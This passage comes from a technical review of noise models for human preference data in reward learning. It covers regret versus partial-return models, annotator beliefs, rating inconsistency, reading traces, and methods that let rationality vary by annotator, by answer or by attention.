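Shrinkage matters more when a developer pools lists with pairwise comparisons. If β really decreases at lower ranks, using a single β gives those ranks too much influence. If the shrinkage instead comes from assuming the wrong noise distribution, a separate β for each rank can improve the fit without correcting that assumption.

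The sizes of the effects in these surveys probably do not carry over to annotators ranking replies. Ranking six familiar game platforms takes little reading, whereas ranking several long replies requires remembering what each one contains. Replies also differ in tone, accuracy and many other unrecorded ways, so tastes and near-copies could cause more instability than they do for products with a few listed features. But annotators usually judge many prompts, while each of the 91 students ranked one set of platforms, so annotators' tastes should be easier to distinguish from random ordering.

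## Studies of people who judge AI behaviour and text

Product surveys use features that a researcher can list, such as price. People who judge robots or chatbots react to behaviour and text instead, and researchers rarely know the true reward behind their answers. Researchers can still test noise models on these people by teaching them a reward before asking any questions, as Ghosal and colleagues did with seven participants, or by checking whether one person's answers are consistent.

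### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied what people respond to when they compare clips of behaviour. They taught crowdworkers how to drive a delivery van around a grid and how the reward worked. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost one dollar on white road and two on brick, while coins added a dollar and roadblocks took one away. Each person then said which clip they preferred in 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

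They compared two noise models that use the same logistic curve but apply it to different quantities. The standard one, which Christiano and colleagues also used, adds up the reward within each clip, a sum called the partial return:

P(A beats B) = σ( Σ r over A − Σ r over B ).

The other uses regret, which is how much reward the clip's actions cost compared with the best possible actions:

P(A beats B) = σ( regret(B) − regret(A) ).

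If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − ( Σ r + V(end) ),

where V is the most reward that the van could still collect from a given position. Suppose each step costs 1 and the van is five steps from its destination. Clip A moves it two steps closer and clip B moves it two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts an even split. Clip A has no regret, while clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives A a 98% chance of winning.

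Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. Neither model could have reached a loss of zero, partly because participants could answer "same", and the loss on that answer is at least 0.69 under both models. The researchers fitted a separate multiplier to each model, which serves as β, so the comparison does not depend on how noisy people were overall.

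The two models also led to different driving. The researchers split the answers into small training sets, learned a reward from each and computed the best policy for it. With about 18 to 90 answers per set, regret produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although regret usually performed slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of clip pairs solely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than random actions.

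#### What regret can identify

Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based answers identify the reward, in a looser sense than the one used so far. This sense requires unlimited data to determine which policies are optimal, but not how large the gaps are. The proof assumes only that the clip with less regret wins more than half the time and that clips with equal regret split evenly. Win rates then determine the order of all clips by regret. The top clips are those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions, so two rewards that produce the same win rates must have the same optimal policies.

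The proof uses only the order, so it also covers annotators who never err or who err at a constant rate. If people used a ranking process to judge regret, their answers would therefore be enough to find the best policy.

Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. An annotator who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. They would give the same order if the win were worth 9, even though the safe action would then be the better choice. An annotator who judges regret ranks the decisions, so they put both outcomes of the risky action above the safe one when the win is worth 11 and below it when the win is worth 9.

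Noisy answers do not solve every problem with partial return. Both clips in a pair have the same length in this setting, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison. But the constant can reverse the goal of a task that ends on arrival, because an agent will avoid arriving if it earns 1 per step instead of losing 1. Skalse and colleagues could determine the constant because they allowed comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

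The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is difficult in unfamiliar tasks. On the delivery map, bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were hard to find. The regret model still fit better there, which suggests that it can do so without people having perfect judgement. For text, the choice between the models often makes no difference. Knox and colleagues note that the models make the same predictions when two clips have the same start, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

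### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model also assumes that people picture perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this with whatever behaviour the annotator expects from the agent. Leaving out discounting, their model is

P(A beats B) = σ( β ( Σ adv over A − Σ adv over B ) ).

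Here adv is the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the annotator expects the agent to do in that position, assuming the agent behaves as expected afterwards. A short route along a cliff has a large advantage for someone who trusts the driver and a negative one for someone who expects the car to drift.

The researchers used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether beliefs affect preferences. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

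People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Without ties, a delta of this size would mean that a random person from the first group preferred cautious driving more than a random person from the second about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

The analysis kept only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The videos may have changed which answers people felt sure of as well as the answers themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Dandekar and colleagues also did not fit the belief model and the regret model to these answers, so the experiment shows that beliefs can shift preferences but does not show that this formula describes how.

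In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and took random actions with probability ε, while the labels were based on an assumed value of ε. For three of the four true values, the agent earned the most when the assumed value was correct, but at ε = 0.1, assuming a perfect agent worked better. At ε = 0.5, labels based on the correct value led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on a perfect agent.

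Annotators' beliefs complicate any noise model in which only β varies. Lowering β moves every win rate towards 50%, but a change of belief can reverse which clip wins. Two annotators with the same reward and different beliefs would therefore seem to have different rewards.

### Inconsistent ratings of text

Nobody can teach annotators a complete reward for chatbot replies, so research on text relies more on measuring consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect a preference. They analysed two datasets of human scores on a 100-point scale: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. They paired similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and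 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure may overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so in the rest the annotator may have liked one reply better. The clearest evidence is the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and language model were all the same. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

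Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. These labels depended heavily on the topic. For example, the researchers classified an inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that anyone might have about it. The proportions therefore depend on the prompts at least as much as on what went on in the annotators' minds.

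The search in PluriHarms found only seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be the same request reworded, and 17% of people's paired ratings for those three differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and another at 0.

#### How inconsistency changes the labels

To get a measure that covers more of PluriHarms, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

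Filtering out the inconsistent annotators therefore changes the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reverses the majority's harmful-or-harmless classification for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reversed the classification of 17 prompts and panels of inconsistent annotators reversed 11.

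This shows that it matters which annotators are selected, but not that the consistent ones are right. Prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all at 95. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They also argue that standard noise models handle errors in one direction poorly, but on a bounded scale even random lapses can produce such errors. If a prompt deserves a rating of 80 out of 100 and an annotator picks a random number from 0 to 100 on 40% of occasions, their average rating is 68. If most prompts deserve ratings above the midpoint, people who lapse more will give lower ratings on average and look more lenient. The link between inconsistency and leniency therefore does not rule out a lapse model.

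The ratios vary smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of careless annotators. The theme accounts for more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the annotator does (a variance of 0.036 compared with 0.008), while traits such as age, education and political views explain almost nothing. A model that permanently classes each person as careful or careless, like the person-level mixture of Hess and colleagues, would miss most of this variation. A mixture model for annotators should probably let the chance of a careless answer depend on the theme.

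### Watching annotators read

If annotators deliberate over some answers and rush others, the difference might be visible in how they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the prompt and both replies, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to see them. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs of replies for helpfulness, so each of the 1,000 pairs had three annotators. They agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

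People returned to a section they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the reply that they went on to choose. The researchers compared the reading of annotators who agreed with that of annotators who disagreed:

| Reading behaviour | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to a section | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the replies | Less common | More common |
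| Average moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% (no significant difference) |

Re-reading goes with agreement, but slow reading and going back and forth go with disagreement. These results do not support a simple split between deliberate, reliable answers and quick, noisy ones, since all signs of deliberation should then go with agreement. A single choice process could explain the slow answers, because two replies with nearly equal rewards would make people hesitate and also divide their votes. Re-reading may be more like a final check, since 74% of the people who re-read anything finished by returning to the reply they chose.

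Annotators who disagreed took only 7% longer per word, so reading speed is a weak guide to whether any single answer is reliable. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since three people can all miss the same factual error.

Even a clear split between slow and fast answers would not separate rational choice from ranking, because an annotator can weigh a reward gap quickly or apply a fixed order slowly. Separating them requires a measure of the reward gap, which de Langis and colleagues did not have. A researcher could estimate the gap from other people's votes on the same pair, then fit separate curves to the slow and fast answers.

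Participants also skipped more of the reply they rejected, especially towards its end. They seem to have decided partway through, so a strong second half may have had little effect on their answers.

### Models in which the noise varies

A noise model can allow some answers to be more reliable than others. Four recent proposals each do this with different information: signs of how strong a preference is, facts about the annotator, the likelihood of a cognitive bias, and attention to the comparison.

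#### Signs of a strong preference

People often answer faster when they have a strong preference. The method in *ResponseRank* sorts an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats the result as a Plackett–Luce ranking of the gaps. If g₁ is the learned gap between winner and loser in the fastest comparison, g₂ the gap in the next, and so on, the order has the probability

P(order) = Π exp(g_j) / ( 1 + Σ exp(g_i) ),

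where the product runs over all the comparisons and the sum over comparison j and every slower one. The 1 stands for an anchor with a gap of zero. It always comes last, which pushes the learned gap for every comparison above zero.

Suppose the learned gaps for two comparisons are 2 and 1. If the annotator answered the first one faster, the probability is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. If they answered the second one faster, it is 0.216. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it ignores the times.

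With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy using 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers gave each simulated group of answers its own speed, and the method handles these differences by comparing times only within a group.

Real response times did not improve scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The data came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four annotations for each pair. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

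The researchers suggest that response times failed because MultiPref also asked annotators to explain and categorise their preferences, which added time to every answer. The success of agreement is less surprising, because the share of the four annotators who prefer a reply is a rough win rate, which the baseline did not use.

The ranking loss itself may also prevent some overfitting. Even random rankings of comparisons improved accuracy over the main baseline on held-out MultiPref answers, though not on RewardBench 2.

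#### A scale that depends on the annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the rationality coefficient depend on information x about the annotator, such as age or expertise:

P(A beats B) = σ( b(x) · ( r(A) − r(B) ) ), with b(x) = b₀(x) + γ · h(x).

The training procedure learns γ and the reward together. The developer fixes the functions b₀ and h in advance, and b₀ must not be zero everywhere, because then the common scale of γ and the reward would be undetermined. With such a b₀, the data can determine both γ and the reward, as well as the sign of b(x), which is negative for people who tend to pick the worse reply. This works only because the developer has assumed part of the scale, so the learned reward can be wrong if b₀ is wrong.

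Liu, Lu and Sun prove that their algorithm's squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, provided it starts close enough to the true values and the data are varied enough. In simulations where the annotators followed the fitted model, their 95% confidence intervals covered the true values in 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of cases with 200, 400 and 600 answers. The intervals' average length fell from 2.55 with 200 answers to 1.26 with 600. An interval of length 1.26 centred on the largest true coefficient, 0.5, would include zero, so 600 answers would often be too few to establish even the sign of a coefficient.

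The formula implies that half of these simulated annotators preferred worse replies, because b(x) is negative whenever x is negative. This is a demanding test of the mathematics, but it is unlikely that half of a real workforce would prefer worse replies.

They also applied the method to real language-model data and found that picking the reply with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimated reward, can improve results. How well the scale works in practice depends on x. The 1,500 participants in PRISM come from 75 countries, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that their demographic traits barely predict inconsistency. The model also has no lapse rate, so it would assign a small scale to someone who answers partly at random. This is the same confusion between w and β that arises at small gaps.

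#### A coefficient that depends on the answer

A single annotator may be reliable on most questions and fall for a cognitive bias on others. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who cares about social justice. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give such answers a lower β:

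β_i = σ( k ( t − D_i ) ).

D_i is a language model's estimate of the probability that the preferred reply reflects a bias, t is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D_i passes t. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D_i = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D_i = 0.8 has a β of 0.05.

The experiments used no human annotators. The researchers paired the correct answer to each question designed to trigger a bias with a biased answer, and labelled the biased one as preferred three times out of four. The language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training on a dataset called CogBias, and only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

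A fixed β could not help because it only rescales the reward, and most of the labels favoured the biased answer. With a separate β for each answer, the minority can outweigh the majority. When the learned gap is near zero, each answer influences it in proportion to its β. Three biased answers with a β of 0.05 therefore have a combined influence of about 0.14, compared with 0.95 for one unbiased answer.

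The method works only if the judging model detects the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β baseline. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse scores that pointed the wrong way.

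This formula behaves more like a weight in a training loss, set separately for each answer, than a strict noise model, because β depends on which answer the person gave. If the correct reply leads by 1, the values above give the correct answer a probability of 0.72 and the biased answer 0.49, which add up to 1.21 rather than 1. With real annotators, the formula would also reduce the influence of anyone whose unusual but genuine preference the judging model mistook for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

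#### Attention to the difference

The model in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives each comparison its own attention multiplier a and default d:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = d + a · ( r(A) − r(B) ).

A comparison can be difficult because the rewards are close or because the important difference is hard to notice. With no default, a gap of 0.4 and full attention (a = 1) gives the better reply a 60% win rate, and so does a gap of 4 with a = 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps. The second case is more worrying for AI safety because it includes fluent replies with a serious hidden flaw.

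Collecting more answers can compensate for low attention, but the number needed to tell which reply is better is proportional to 1/(a² · gap²). If attention (a) falls to a tenth, it takes about 100 times as many answers.

Uneven attention can lead Bradley–Terry training to rank options in the wrong order even when people compare all pairs equally often. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the attention multipliers are 0.1 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.05 for A and C. A beats both rivals 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62.2% of the time. The better option wins every pair, but Bradley–Terry training ranks B first because B beats C by a much larger margin than A beats either rival. The mixed annotator does not cause this problem when all pairs are compared equally often.

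The paper tests its theory on two kinds of human data. One is votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. When the log-odds of each model beating the next were summed around loops of models, the totals differed from zero by more than sampling error could explain, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes exactly. Uneven attention would have this effect, but so would a mixture of choosing and ranking, or voters with different tastes.

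The second dataset contains perceptual comparisons, with records of response times and gaze. How steeply accuracy rose with the size of the difference varied sixfold between people. For a gap of 1, someone with a β of 0.5 has a 62% chance of choosing the better option, while someone with a β of 3 has a 95% chance. Gaze shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount, as a default would, and response times gave information about the size of the gap that single answers did not. This suggests that response times can be useful for quick judgements, even though they failed for MultiPref, where annotators had to read long replies and answer further questions.

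### Estimating the mixture itself

None of these eight studies estimates how often annotators use a choice process and how often they use a ranking process. *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons to train a reward model, not to describe how people answer. In the attention model, answers ignore the gap when attention is zero and only the default remains. But a default can favour either option, whereas a ranking process usually favours the better one.

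The delivery data would suit a first attempt because the researchers know the regret of every clip. They could check whether people's accuracy falls to 50% as the difference in regret between two clips shrinks, or levels off higher, as the mixed annotator's does at 66%. With about 40 answers on very close pairs, an accuracy of 66% would be two standard errors above 50%.

All amounts in the task are whole dollars, so the closest unequal pairs differ by one dollar, which may not be small enough for this test. Participants would also have to notice the difference. Someone who overlooks a single coin will answer at random or say "same", which could hide a ranking process that works well whenever people see which clip is better.
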